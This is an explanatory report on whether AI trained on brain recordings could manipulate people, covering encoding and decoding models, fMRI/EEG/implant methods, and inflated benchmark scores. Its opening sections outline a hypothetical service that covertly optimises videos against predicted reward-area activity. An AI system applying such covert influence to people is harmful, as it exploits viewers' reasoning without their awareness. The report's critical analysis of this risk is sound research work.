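# Whether AI trained on brain recordings could manipulate people in ways that text cannot

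## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers train some AI models on recordings of human brain activity. A decoding model takes brain activity as input and outputs what the person perceived, intended or felt. An encoding model takes an image, a video or a sentence as input and outputs the brain activity it should evoke. Neuroscientists use both to study how the brain represents the world, and doctors have begun to use decoders to restore communication to people who cannot speak. The same models might also help someone influence people, perhaps in ways that persuasive text cannot match.

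A video service that wants a viewer to buy something could use an encoding model to choose among a thousand clips. The model predicts the response to each clip in a brain area that the service's engineers associate with reward, and the app plays the clip with the highest score. The brain area, which the engineers pick in advance, is called the region of interest. In a more ambitious version, a video generator makes fifty variants of the winning clip, the model scores them, and the generator works from the best, repeating the cycle until the score stops rising. This search is called stimulus optimisation. The viewer wears no sensor and has never been in a scanner, because the model was trained on recordings from volunteers. The viewer is also never given an argument. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2*, from March 2026, presents a model that predicts brain responses to complex stimuli, so one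 component of such a service exists, but that doesn't show that the rest would work.

A service like this could do much the same without any brain data. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Sunstein describes a platform whose AI learns which videos each user is likely to click on and builds a personal feed from them. Spot and Web's *L'IA misura le emozioni degli spot* (2026) reported on a System1 tool that draws on 18 million viewer reactions and analyses up to a hundred videos at once to predict how consumers will feel. Clicks and reactions are easy to collect and closely related to the outcomes advertisers care about. A model trained on brain recordings therefore adds to the risk only if it predicts those outcomes better than clicks and reactions do, not just better than chance.

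### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but they usually start by distinguishing it from rational persuasion and coercion. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) draw these distinctions in a way that suits digital systems. On their account, persuading someone means offering them reasons they can evaluate, and coercing someone means narrowing their options until only one rational course remains. Both happen in the open, whereas manipulation is hidden. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weak point in someone's decision-making, in a way the person does not notice and could not easily discover by trying to work out what moved them.

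The video service fits this definition fairly well. Its users know that software picks the clips, but not that it ranks them by predicted activity in a reward area of the brain, and they could not discover this by introspection. A notice in the settings menu would make the ranking less secret, but it probably would not help much, because viewers who had read it still could not tell which of their wishes came from the clips.

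Manipulation can also be open. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives the examples of guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which the target usually notices. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Others define it as trickery, an attempt to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. On the trickery view, a clip manipulates if it produces a craving or a fear out of proportion to the situation, whatever the viewer knows about the algorithm.

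Other accounts, which seem a natural fit for a technology aimed at the brain, hold that manipulation bypasses reason. These accounts are too narrow or too broad, depending on what "bypass" means. If it means that deliberation plays no part at all, then only things like subliminal messages and hypnosis qualify, and popular writing greatly exaggerates the power of both. If it means any influence that is not rational, then graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview both count as manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for AI systems, and adds that bypassed reasoning is harder to turn into a workable test than hidden influence is.

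Here, manipulation means influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, usually without the person's awareness. The words "exploiting" and "usually" make the definition broad enough to include guilt trips, but they also make its boundary less precise. The definition leaves open whether a given case is wrong. Sunstein argues for defining manipulation before judging it, and allows that a doctor might manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk.

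The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes everyday manipulative tactics from "global manipulation", the radical reprogramming of all or most of someone's mental states. It lists direct neurological engineering among the imagined means of global manipulation. A device that shifted one mood in one direction would fall somewhere between the two kinds of manipulation, and few philosophers have explored how they are connected.

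These definitions apply to any medium. An email can manipulate people, and a documentary can persuade them with evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models. In rational persuasion, the evidence has to hold up when the target examines it, while harmful manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that general-purpose AI systems can already produce persuasive content, so ordinary text is the baseline.

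"Beyond text" could then mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. The mildest is the use of pictures, film or sound, which can move people without stating anything. A stronger meaning is an effect outside the person's awareness, for instance from an image altered too slightly for the viewer to notice. The strongest is a device changing brain activity directly, which gives the person no message to interpret or dispute.

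### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue uses more oxygen, and the body responds by sending more oxygenated blood than the tissue needs. The scanner detects the change because haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-computer interface*, put the peak of this blood response at 3 to 6 seconds after the neural activity begins; Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, put it at 6 to 8. Faster scanning does not remove the delay, because it comes from the blood flow (*Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*, 2026). However, fMRI gives fine spatial detail, including in structures deep inside the brain. It divides the brain into voxels, small volume elements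 typically a few millimetres wide.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up electric fields from large groups of neurons firing together. It can time a response to the millisecond but locates it only roughly, because the skull and scalp weaken and blur the fields. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the accompanying magnetic fields, which pass through bone with little distortion. MEG therefore locates responses more accurately, but it largely misses deep structures and needs an elaborate installation.

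Implanted electrodes record from inside the skull. Surgeons can lay strips or grids of them on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG), push thin probes into deeper tissue, or insert arrays of microelectrodes fine enough to record single neurons. According to Jain and colleagues, invasive sensors have a signal-to-noise ratio roughly a hundred times that of scalp EEG. Healthy people do not get these implants. The recordings typically come from patients with drug-resistant epilepsy, whose surgeons implant electrodes to find the source of the seizures (*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, 2026).

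The resolutions in the table follow Zhang and colleagues and Jain and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues assigned the portability ratings. In *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025) roughly estimated the hourly costs from the published prices of a few American and European providers. The two fMRI prices are for scanners with different magnet strengths, measured in tesla (T).

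| Method | Spatial resolution | Temporal resolution | Cost | Portable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Centimetres | Milliseconds | About $263 an hour | Yes |
| MEG | Under a centimetre | Milliseconds | About $550 an hour | No |
| fMRI | Millimetres | Seconds | About $935 (3T) or $1,093 (7T) an hour | No |
| ECoG (implant) | Millimetres | Under a millisecond | High, with surgery | Yes |
| Microelectrodes (implant) | Down to a single neuron | Very fine, single spikes | High, with surgery | Yes |

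These options limit anyone who wants to influence people at scale. The only cheap method that people can wear without surgery gives the blurriest picture. The scanner gives a much clearer one, but people cannot use it at home. It can still collect training data from volunteers, and a model trained on those data can then run on any computer.

### Decoding, encoding and the noise ceiling

Modern image decoders usually turn a brain signal into a picture in several steps. In the pipeline that Banville and colleagues describe, an existing computer-vision model first converts each image the volunteers saw into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A second model learns to predict that list from the brain recording. An image generator can then draw a picture from the predicted list. This picture can mislead, because a good generator will produce a convincing image even when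 the prediction is poor, and some of the detail may come from the generator rather than the brain.

Encoding models need the same paired data. The Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* describes the usual procedure for fMRI. Volunteers watch or listen to something in the scanner. Researchers describe the stimulus at each moment as a set of features, such as the amount of motion in each part of the screen or the kinds of object in view. They then fit a regression for each voxel, which gives every feature a weight at each of several delays to account for the slow blood response. Finally, they test the predictions on recordings kept out of the training, because a model with many features can fit its training data and still fail on new data.

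The fitted weights can also be used to design stimuli, because they describe the combination of features that should activate each voxel most strongly. This is why encoding models raise the question of influence at least as much as "mind-reading" decoders do. A stimulus designed this way relies on correlations in the training data, though, and may not work if it is unlike the stimuli in that data.

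How good can such a model get? Brain recordings are noisy, and the same person watching the same film twice produces two different recordings. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach given that variation. *TRIBE* (2025), a paper on a model that predicts fMRI responses, estimates it from films that each participant watched twice. If $\rho_{self}$ is the correlation between the two viewings, the ceiling is

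$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + 1/\rho_{self}}}$$

and dividing the model's own correlation by $\rho_{max}$ gives its normalised score. Suppose the two viewings correlate at 0.2. The ceiling is then about 0.58, and a model that correlates with the recording at 0.29 has a normalised score of 0.5. That sounds respectable, and as a piece of modelling it may be. The same model accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the recording.

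The noise ceiling calculation treats whatever differs between two viewings as noise, including surprise, boredom and passing moods. A model could therefore reach the ceiling and still miss these states, which would matter to someone trying to catch a viewer at a weak moment.

### Three routes to influence

The video service uses offline design. Developers train an encoding model on volunteers' brain recordings, search for a stimulus that scores well on the model, and show it to people who took no part in the research. Viewers need only a screen or a loudspeaker, so one design can reach millions of people without any of them consenting to a measurement. But the model contains no information about a particular viewer's brain, or about whether that viewer is tired or looking away. Developers could tune the model to one person, but only after recording that person's brain.

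Live adjustment requires a sensor on the target. In what engineers call a closed loop, a decoder repeatedly estimates the person's state and software changes the next image or sound in response. The recording method matters because a scene may end before the fMRI response to it peaks, whereas EEG is fast enough and comes in consumer headsets. People are likely to notice a sensor on their head, but its purpose can be easily concealed. Someone who puts on a headset to play a game has not, by doing so, agreed to let the game steer their mood.

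Neurostimulation changes brain activity directly, with electricity, magnetic fields, ultrasound or light, rather than through a sensory stimulus. The person must sit under a device, wear one or have an implant. Deep-brain electrodes can both record and stimulate, so a single implant can in principle run a closed loop. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on the website of MIT's computing college, names behavioural influence through such loops as the most concerning long-term risk of two-way brain interfaces. It also asserts that there is no practical obstacle to moving from steadying a patient's mood to nudging a person's behaviour. The essay gives no experiment to support this claim, and changing how someone votes or what they buy is a large step beyond improving their mood.

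### The chain that each route must complete

Whatever the equipment, influence of this kind has to get through four links.

1. Predict activity: a model forecasts how a particular brain will respond to a new stimulus or a new stimulation setting.
2. Change activity: the real brain responds as forecast, and differently from how it responds to an ordinary stimulus or a sham.
3. Change perception or feeling: the person sees, hears or feels something different, and their reports or behaviour show it.
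4. Change belief or choice: the person ends up thinking, buying or voting differently.

The neuroscientist Martin Schrimpf, who builds models of the brain's vision and language systems, argued in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain* (2025) that accurate models of cognition should make it possible to induce specific perceptual experiences. He may be right, but his argument goes straight from the first link to the third, and each step needs its own test. For example, a brain area that responds during craving may also respond during surprise, so a stimulus could activate the area without affecting craving.

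The correlation also weakens with each step from predicted brain activity to behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that predicted activity correlates at 0.5 with real activity, real activity at 0.5 with what the viewer feels, and the feeling at 0.5 with what the viewer buys. If those are the only connections and they are all linear, the prediction correlates with the purchase at 0.125 and explains less than 2% of the variance in purchases. That might still be useful to a platform with a hundred million users, but it is close to negligible for a single person.

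Even if the choice at the end of the chain changes, the brain model may not be the reason. A clip designed for its effect on a reward area may sell more shoes because it is bright, fast and full of faces, and a designer with no brain data could have made it. To find out whether the brain model mattered, researchers have to compare the clip with stimuli chosen using behavioural data alone.

This report covers decoding first, because live adjustment depends on reading words, images, moods or preferences from a recording. It then covers the first three links of the chain, which are encoding models, designed stimuli that drive chosen brain regions, and designed images that alter what people see. Live adjustment and neurostimulation follow separately because each has its own hardware and limits. The report then covers the fourth link, which concerns how useful brain data is compared with clicks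 and purchases, and then the laws that govern the recordings and their use.

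## Decoding words and images from brain recordings

Adjusting a stimulus to someone's brain signals only makes sense if the decoder supplies information the software lacks. A video service already has data on which clip is playing and which words a user types, so decoding either adds nothing. Decoding a remembered scene or a sentence the user thought but kept private would provide new information. Most published decoders recover what someone is watching, hearing or typing, largely because researchers need to know the right answer to train and score a decoder. A few recent ones recover recalled videos and silently imagined sentences.

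### From a scan to a sentence

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, built a decoder that generates an English description of the video a person is watching. Six volunteers watched 2,180 short silent videos in an fMRI scanner, and Horikawa kept 72 of the videos out of training to test the decoder. Horikawa shifted each recording by four seconds to allow for the slow blood response, then averaged the activity over the length of the video.

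Online workers wrote 20 captions for each video, and the language model DeBERTa-large converted every caption into numerical features that represent its meaning. Horikawa fitted a linear regression that predicts these features from activity across the whole brain. Given a recording of someone watching a new video, the regression predicts that video's features.

The last step turns that list into words using a second language model, RoBERTa, which fills gaps in text. The search starts from a meaningless placeholder. In each round, it hides or inserts words at random, RoBERTa fills the gaps, and the search computes features for every candidate sentence. It then keeps the candidates whose features are closest to those predicted from the brain recording. The process repeats 100 times, producing fragments at first and full sentences later.

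Horikawa compared each finished description with the captions of 100 different videos, and it matched the right one about half the time, against 1% by chance. The recordings were averaged over five viewings, which a live system would not have. Leaving out the brain's language areas barely changed the result, so the decoder was probably picking up the meaning of the scene rather than words the volunteers were saying to themselves.

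The volunteers also closed their eyes and replayed the test videos from memory. The same decoder, trained only on recordings made during viewing, identified the recalled video among 100 candidates almost 40% of the time for the best volunteers, and less often for the others. A video service has no other way to learn which video someone is recalling. But the volunteers had practised recalling these videos, and just before each attempt they read a description of the one to recall. Because the fMRI signal lags behind brain activity, some of it could have come from the reading. Horikawa also ran the decoder on the reading period and found lower accuracy, closer to chance for most volunteers, which makes that explanation less likely. Horikawa did not test the decoder on daydreaming, and lists spontaneous imagery as future work.

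### How much the language model adds

A decoder can produce a well-formed sentence or a convincing picture even when the recording contributes little. Horikawa tested for this in two ways. Shuffling the words of a finished description made its features match those decoded from the brain less closely, which suggests that the recording held information about how the things in a scene relate to each other. When Horikawa trained the regression on captions with scrambled word order, the output was scrambled too, although it still contained suitable words, so RoBERTa had not imposed the grammar by itself.

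The scrambled captions also show how strongly the training text shapes the output. Horikawa asked the caption writers to describe what they saw rather than their emotional reactions, and the decoder's descriptions rarely mention feelings. The decoder may also rely on what usually happens in a scene. Horikawa did not test unusual scenes, such as a man biting a dog, where this would produce the wrong sentence.

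Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, connected brain scans to a language model more directly. Their system, CorText, divides the brain into regions and converts each region's activity into the kind of vector that the language model Llama 3.1 uses for words. It places these vectors in front of a typed question, such as a request for a caption, and Llama writes the answer. Bosch and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four people, using a public set of fMRI recordings made while the four looked at photographs.

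The researchers scored each caption by its similarity to captions that people had written for the same photograph. For the first participant, the most common score was 0.81, while human captions of the same photograph scored 0.87 against each other. A control model trained on shuffled recordings had no information from the brain to use and wrote roughly the same sentence for every photograph, but it still scored 0.46, more than half the human score.

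Many of the test photographs in this dataset resemble the training ones, so a decoder can also do well by recognising a familiar category. Bosch and colleagues therefore retrained CorText without any pictures of zebras. When they gave the new model a recording of someone looking at a zebra, it described a horse or a giraffe, sometimes in a savanna. The recording evidently contained information about a four-legged animal in a certain landscape, and the model filled in the species from its training. When the researchers asked it to choose between a zebra, a surfer and an aeroplane, it chose the zebra every time it gave a valid answer.

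Bosch and colleagues also edited the recordings. Raising the values at the 1% of points that respond most selectively to faces made CorText mention people more often for scenes that contained none. They liken this to stimulating the brain, but they changed only the data, so the experiment is not evidence that stimulating those points would make someone see a face.

### Word errors and gist

Researchers usually score transcription with the word error rate (WER). If a decoded sentence contains $S$ substituted words, $D$ missing words and $I$ extra words, and the true sentence has $N$ words, then

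$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation applied to characters. Suppose a patient means "the nurse will bring my glasses" and the decoder outputs "the nurse will bring me classes". Two of the six words are wrong, so the WER is 33%, but only two of the 31 characters (counting spaces) are wrong, so the CER is about 6%. If the output is instead "she is fetching her spectacles", five words are wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 100%, even though a carer would probably understand the sentence.

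The best-known fMRI language decoder paraphrased what people heard. In the system, published in 2023 by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues, a language model proposed ways to continue a sentence and an encoding model predicted the brain activity that each continuation should evoke. The system kept the continuations that best fitted the recording. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the preprint, its word error rate was between 92% and 94%, but this figure is misleading because the decoder aimed at the gist. In one story, the narrator wanted to scream, cry or run away, but instead said "leave me alone". The decoder kept the screaming, the crying and the demand to be left alone, but attributed the demand to an unnamed woman. Software that used this output to judge the listener's situation would identify the topic but confuse the people involved.

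Scores from different tasks should not be compared directly. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) distinguish choosing from a list of candidates, transcribing exact words and reconstructing meaning, because all three can produce a line of text. Horikawa's 50% is a score for choosing from a list, not the share of words decoded correctly.

### Typed sentences

Meta's Brain2Qwerty tries to recover the exact wording of sentences from brain recordings. Levy, Zhang and colleagues published the first version in Nature Neuroscience as *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (2026). They recorded 35 healthy volunteers with MEG or EEG as they typed sentences they had just memorised. The preprint, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), describes the network's three stages. The first processes half-second windows of the signal, the second combines the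 windows across a sentence, and the third uses a language model to correct the spelling and wording.

The average character error rate (CER) with MEG was 29%, ranging from 18% for the best participant to 47% for the weakest. With EEG it was 65%, or nearly two characters in three wrong. This poor EEG score is the relevant one for live adjustment at home.

The preprint's error analysis suggests that the decoder relies mainly on brain activity involved in moving the fingers, with some contribution from higher-level thought. It could probably decode little from someone who thinks of a sentence without moving their hands. If the person is typing, a keyboard log records the same text without errors.

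Brain2Qwerty v2 followed in June 2026. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used 22,000 sentences from nine people and reached an average word error rate of 39%. For the best participant, half of the sentences had at most one wrong word. The researchers credit part of the gain to AI agents that repeatedly rewrote the decoding software. Accuracy rose with the amount of data, so more recordings should improve it further.

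Sources disagree about whether v2 runs in real time. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* describes "real-time sentence decoding", while The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reported that it cannot do this. The Next Web also pointed out that the system learns from typing, which its intended users cannot do. The scanner fills a room. Meta's team hopes to use portable sensors that work at room temperature, and half the scanner's sensors already give nearly full performance, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

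### Implants and inner speech

Implanted electrodes work better and need less training data. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) cites as a landmark a 2021 study in which David Moses and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a man with paralysis, with a median word error rate of 25.6% on a 50-word vocabulary. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two people with paralysis typed by attempting finger movements, and the decoder needed as few as 30 sentences of calibration.

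In all of these systems, the person tries to speak or move. Decoding inner speech, the silent voice in which people talk to themselves, is closer to what most people mean by mind-reading. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoded it from implants in four people with paralysis. They found that attempted, inner and heard speech share a representation in motor cortex, the area that controls movement. A device built to decode attempted speech might therefore also pick up words its user meant to keep private. The study found some evidence of this, decoding aspects of private inner speech while participants performed tasks such as counting, according to the highlights reprinted in MindBlog's *A brain-computer interface that reads inner thoughts* (2025).

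In December 2026 a group called RuxyTrace used the public recordings from that experiment to connect one participant's implant data to Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight language model. The Russian news report *Ваши мысли больше не только ваши* (Antipov, 2026) describes the method. A small network converts the signals from 128 electrodes into numbers and feeds them into the 18th of Qwen's 28 layers, and Qwen needs no retraining. Of 100 silently imagined sentences, Qwen reproduced 21 word for word and got one word wrong in another 23. When the researchers substituted recordings from other sentences, it reproduced none exactly, so the correct sentences depended on the brain data.

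RuxyTrace also tested whether Qwen could pick the right description of each sentence from four options. Qwen picked correctly 62 times out of 100 when it wrote out the sentence first, but 25 times, the rate expected by chance, when it answered straight away. The signals apparently helped Qwen spell out words without giving it direct access to their meaning. RuxyTrace used archived data from a participant who had deliberately imagined sentences built from 50 everyday words, and nobody tried to decode stray thoughts or memories.

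### High scores without brain data

Some researchers scored EEG-to-text models using teacher forcing. The model writes a sentence one word at a time, and at each step the researchers give it the correct preceding words in place of its own guesses. This is normal in training, but in a test it lets the model predict many words from the preceding text alone. Given "the nurse will bring my", a model could guess "glasses" without any recording. In a fair test, the model continues from its own output, and researchers repeat the test with random noise in place of the EEG. If the model scores as well with noise, it isn't decoding the EEG.

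A subtler fault affected a method for decoding heard or read words from MEG and EEG. Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues, in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025), reported 20% accuracy at picking the right word out of 50, compared with 39.5% for an electrode implanted in motor cortex. Their network takes a three-second window of signal from the start of each word and processes all the windows in a sentence together. People say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. By lining up the overlaps, the network can work out the time between words, and so roughly how long each one lasted. That can help it guess the word, because a very short word is more likely to be "the" than "spectacles".

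Jayalath and Parker Jones tested how much this timing explains. They compared artificial signals that contained no brain activity with MEG recordings of one person listening to audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences.

| Input to the network | Accuracy over 50 words |
|---|---|
| MEG, all windows together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, all windows together | 22.0% |
| Time between words only | 22.9% |
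| MEG, each window alone | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal, no overlap | 5.8% |

The artificial signal did almost as well as the brain recordings. The effect appeared in another 32 people and in further datasets. It also fits the original results. Of the nine datasets that d'Ascoli and colleagues analysed, two gave every word the same amount of time, and processing the windows together brought no benefit in those two.

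Some decoding survives this test. Jayalath and Parker Jones built a new decoder that processes each word separately, so it cannot exploit the overlap, and combined it with a language model. A candidate sentence of $n$ words gets the score

$$\text{score} = (b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n) + \lambda \log P$$

Here $b_1$ is the brain evidence for the first word, $b_2$ for the second, and so on. $P$ is the probability that the language model gives the whole sentence after reading a prompt, and $\lambda$ sets how much that probability counts. On 100 simple sentences of the kind a patient might need, the word error rate was 74.3% with the brain evidence alone and 73.8% with the language model alone. Combining them lowered it to 36.6%. Replacing the brain data with noise raised it to 97.1%, so the recordings did contribute.

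However, the test conditions favored the decoder. It was given five recordings of every word and the time each word began, and it chose from only 92 words. With one recording per word, the word error rate was 65.6%. The prompt also described the patient's situation. With a generic prompt, the error rate rose from 36.6% to 55.2%, so much of the accuracy came from information about what patients usually ask for. A platform with data on a user's habits could supply a similar prompt, but it would then be hard to tell how much of the output came from the user's brain and how much from that data.

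Jayalath and Parker Jones ran a similar check on the first Brain2Qwerty and found that timing explained little of its performance. The second version does not use windows aligned to keystrokes, so it cannot take this shortcut.

The EEG evidence that has held up supports a more modest claim. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, showed one person about 240,000 words, one at a time, and decoded them from 19 dry electrodes. The right word was among the decoder's top ten guesses reliably more often than in control runs with permuted data. Jain varied the typography to limit the effect of the words' appearance, but appearance may still explain part of this result, because removing the electrodes nearest the visual areas cut the gain by about a third. *Brain-CLIPLM* argues that EEG holds compressed meaning rather than whole sentences. Its system decodes keywords and has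 a language model write a sentence around them. The control tests support the decoded keywords, but the language model guesses the rest of the sentence.

### Data, transfer and resistance

Nearly all of these decoders need a cooperative volunteer and a lot of time. The table gives the amount of recording from each person, including test data in some cases.

| Decoder | Method | What it recovers | Data per person |
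|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | fMRI | Gist of heard stories | 16 hours |
| Horikawa | fMRI | Viewed and recalled videos | About 17 hours |
| Bosch and colleagues | fMRI | Captions of viewed photographs | 40 sessions |
| Zhang and colleagues | MEG | Typed sentences | 10 hours |
| Jayalath and Parker Jones | MEG | Heard words | About 80 hours |
| Jain | EEG | Silently read words | About 49 hours |
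| RuxyTrace, in Antipov | Implant | Imagined sentences | About 1,000 recordings |
| Jude and colleagues | Implant | Attempted typing | As few as 30 sentences |

Given these figures, it is unlikely that anyone could secretly train a sentence decoder on a stranger in a scanner. The risk is greater with a headset that someone wears every day. A person who played a game for an hour a day while wearing one would produce 49 hours of EEG in seven weeks, and the game could label the recordings automatically by logging what was on the screen at each moment. Jain's decoder was still improving when the data ran out, but it was far from being able to read a sentence.

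Sharing a decoder between people would remove much of this burden. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that Tang and colleagues' decoder worked only for the person it was trained on. Bosch and colleagues also trained each model on one person. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, however, Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) improved word decoding across people, for both heard and imagined speech, by adding information from language models during training. Horikawa warns that better methods for aligning one brain with another could weaken the protection that long, voluntary recording sessions now give.

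A person can also resist a trained decoder. Tang and colleagues played volunteers a story while they silently named and imagined animals or told themselves a different story, and the decoder could not reproduce the story they were hearing. But resisting takes continuous effort, and people have to know that a decoder is running. A player who thinks a headset is only a game controller has no reason to resist. The mental task itself can also produce words that a decoder can pick up, as Kunz and colleagues found with counting.

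Kunz and colleagues proposed a safeguard that requires no such effort. The implant stays locked until its user silently says a password, "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang", which rarely comes up in ordinary thought. RuxyTrace tested the idea on its own system, and the lock blocked all 33 recordings it should have, although with so few trials the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. The lock opened for the correct password in 35 of 47 attempts, so a user would have to repeat it about a quarter of the time.

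## Decoding mood, attention and preference

For someone deciding when to show an advert, knowing whether the viewer is bored, tired, frightened or enjoying the clip would be more useful than a transcript of the viewer's thoughts. These states affect how long people keep watching and how critically they judge what they see. A second reading of the viewer's state after the advert would show whether it had worked, and a system that adjusts its stimuli live needs that signal. In *The marriage of neurotechnologies and AI*, Chiurco, Favaro and colleagues (2026) say that people often exaggerate how well machines can read minds, and worry more about "mind-mining", in which software infers someone's preferences from brain data.

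A mental state also looks easier to decode than a sentence, because the decoder chooses among only a few options and a mood usually lasts long enough to average many seconds of signal. The difficulty is knowing which state the person was actually in.

### Labels for a feeling

Researchers can check a decoder of typed text against the keys the person pressed, but they have no comparable record of mood, so each dataset uses a substitute. In SEED, a widely used EEG dataset, 15 people watched film clips that the researchers had chosen as positive, neutral or negative. Every second of a recording takes its clip's label, so data from a viewer who was bored by a funny clip is still labeled positive.

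DEAP, another common dataset, relies on the volunteers' own ratings. Its 32 participants watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated each from 1 to 9 for liking, dominance, arousal (how stirred up they felt) and valence (how pleasant the feeling was). Researchers usually split the ratings into high and low at 5. Each rating applies to the whole minute, including any moments when the person's mind wandered. The SEED-VIG dataset measures drowsiness by the proportion of time the eyes are closed, which a camera could record without EEG.

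To decode a state, software typically cuts the EEG into short windows and measures the strength of the signal at each electrode in several frequency bands. With 62 electrodes and five bands, each window becomes 310 numbers, and a classifier learns which combinations go with which label. Newer systems, called EEG foundation models, learn general features from large collections of recordings, sometimes tens of thousands of hours, before being trained to recognize emotions.

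### Familiar people and new people

A decoder can be tested on new recordings from people in its training data or on people outside that data, which is harder. *LibEER* (2024), a benchmark of EEG emotion decoders, ran both tests under a common protocol. The table gives the accuracy of the best method on each test.

| Dataset | People | Task | Chance | Same person | New person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
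| SEED | 15 | 3 emotions | 33% | 82.6% | 64.4% |
| SEED-IV | 15 | 4 emotions | 25% | 54.6% | 56.1% |
| SEED-V | 16 | 5 emotions | 20% | 65.5% | 44.3% |
| DEAP | 32 | High or low valence | 50% | 59.2% | 57.8% |

On SEED and SEED-V, the decoders score about 20 points lower on a new person. On SEED-IV they score no lower, although the best-scoring method there was designed specifically for new people. The DEAP scores are poor in both tests, and may be worse than they look, because always guessing the more common rating can score above 50%.

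More recent results on people already in the training data are still modest. *B[FM]$^2$* (2026) reached 49% on the five SEED-V emotions, against 42% for the next best model in its comparison. Researchers often split this dataset as *NeuroOnline* (2026) does, using five of each session's 15 clips for training, five for validation and five for testing. Everyone in the test set is therefore also in the training set.

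*OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten foundation models, mainly on new people. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category so that a common category gives no advantage. The best model on SEED scored 54%, where chance is 33%. On a two-way emotion task using short videos, the format closest to a social media feed, the model that ranked first overall scored 51%, where chance is 50%. Another model scored 44% at distinguishing three levels of alertness, where chance is 33%. These scores come from a simple classifier trained on top of each fixed model. Lu and colleagues also retrained the models in full, which changed their ranking substantially and suggested that some benefit a good deal from it.

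Attention decoding also works less well on new people. When 33 listeners heard two competing speakers, one model identified the side they were attending to 80% of the time for people in its training data. For new people, the highest-ranked model scored 52% and most of the others fell below 50%. The 80% may be too high, because if each listener mostly attended to one side, the model could have recognised the listener instead of decoding their attention.

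EEG decoding works much better for coarser states, such as stages of sleep. In people it hadn't been trained on, one of the models identified which of five sleep stages they were in 69% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Headsets could therefore plausibly detect that a wearer has fallen asleep long before they can detect whether the wearer likes a video.

### How a divided session inflates the score

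Many published accuracies are far higher than these, often because of how the researchers divided their data. Suppose a volunteer watches a happy clip and a sad clip, each a minute long, and a researcher cuts the recordings into 120 one-second pieces. EEG drifts slowly as the volunteer tires or the electrodes shift, so each second closely resembles the seconds next to it, whatever the volunteer feels.

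The researcher now shuffles the pieces and holds back a fifth of them for testing. The chance that both neighbours of a test piece are also held back is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the training data includes at least one adjacent second with the correct label. The classifier can match pieces by their drift and score almost perfectly without learning anything about happiness, but it would do no better than chance on a third clip.

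Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, measured this effect on DEAP. Accuracy at telling high from low valence was about 53% with whole one-minute recordings. It passed 90% when they cut each recording into six pieces and shuffled them, and approached 100% with 60 pieces. When they kept all the pieces of a recording together, accuracy stayed around 52%. They then put an EEG cap on a watermelon, gave stretches of the recording random labels, and saw similar inflation. Of the 101 DEAP papers they reviewed, 58 appeared to have split the data by shuffling pieces, and nearly 87% contained at least one of four errors that can inflate scores.

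Testing on new people avoids this problem but leaves another. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) points out that the new people usually watch the same clips as the people in the training data. Because each clip has a fixed emotion label, a decoder that recognises the clip can give the right label without detecting the person's emotion. The paper tested three published methods on new people, using clips that were either in the training data or new to the decoder. One method correctly labelled clips as positive or negative 82% of the time when they were in the training data and 61% when they were not, with chance at 50%. That is a gap of 21 points, but the paper puts the real loss at 26 because its procedure slightly favoured the new clips. Across all the methods and datasets, the loss ranged from 2 to 44 points.

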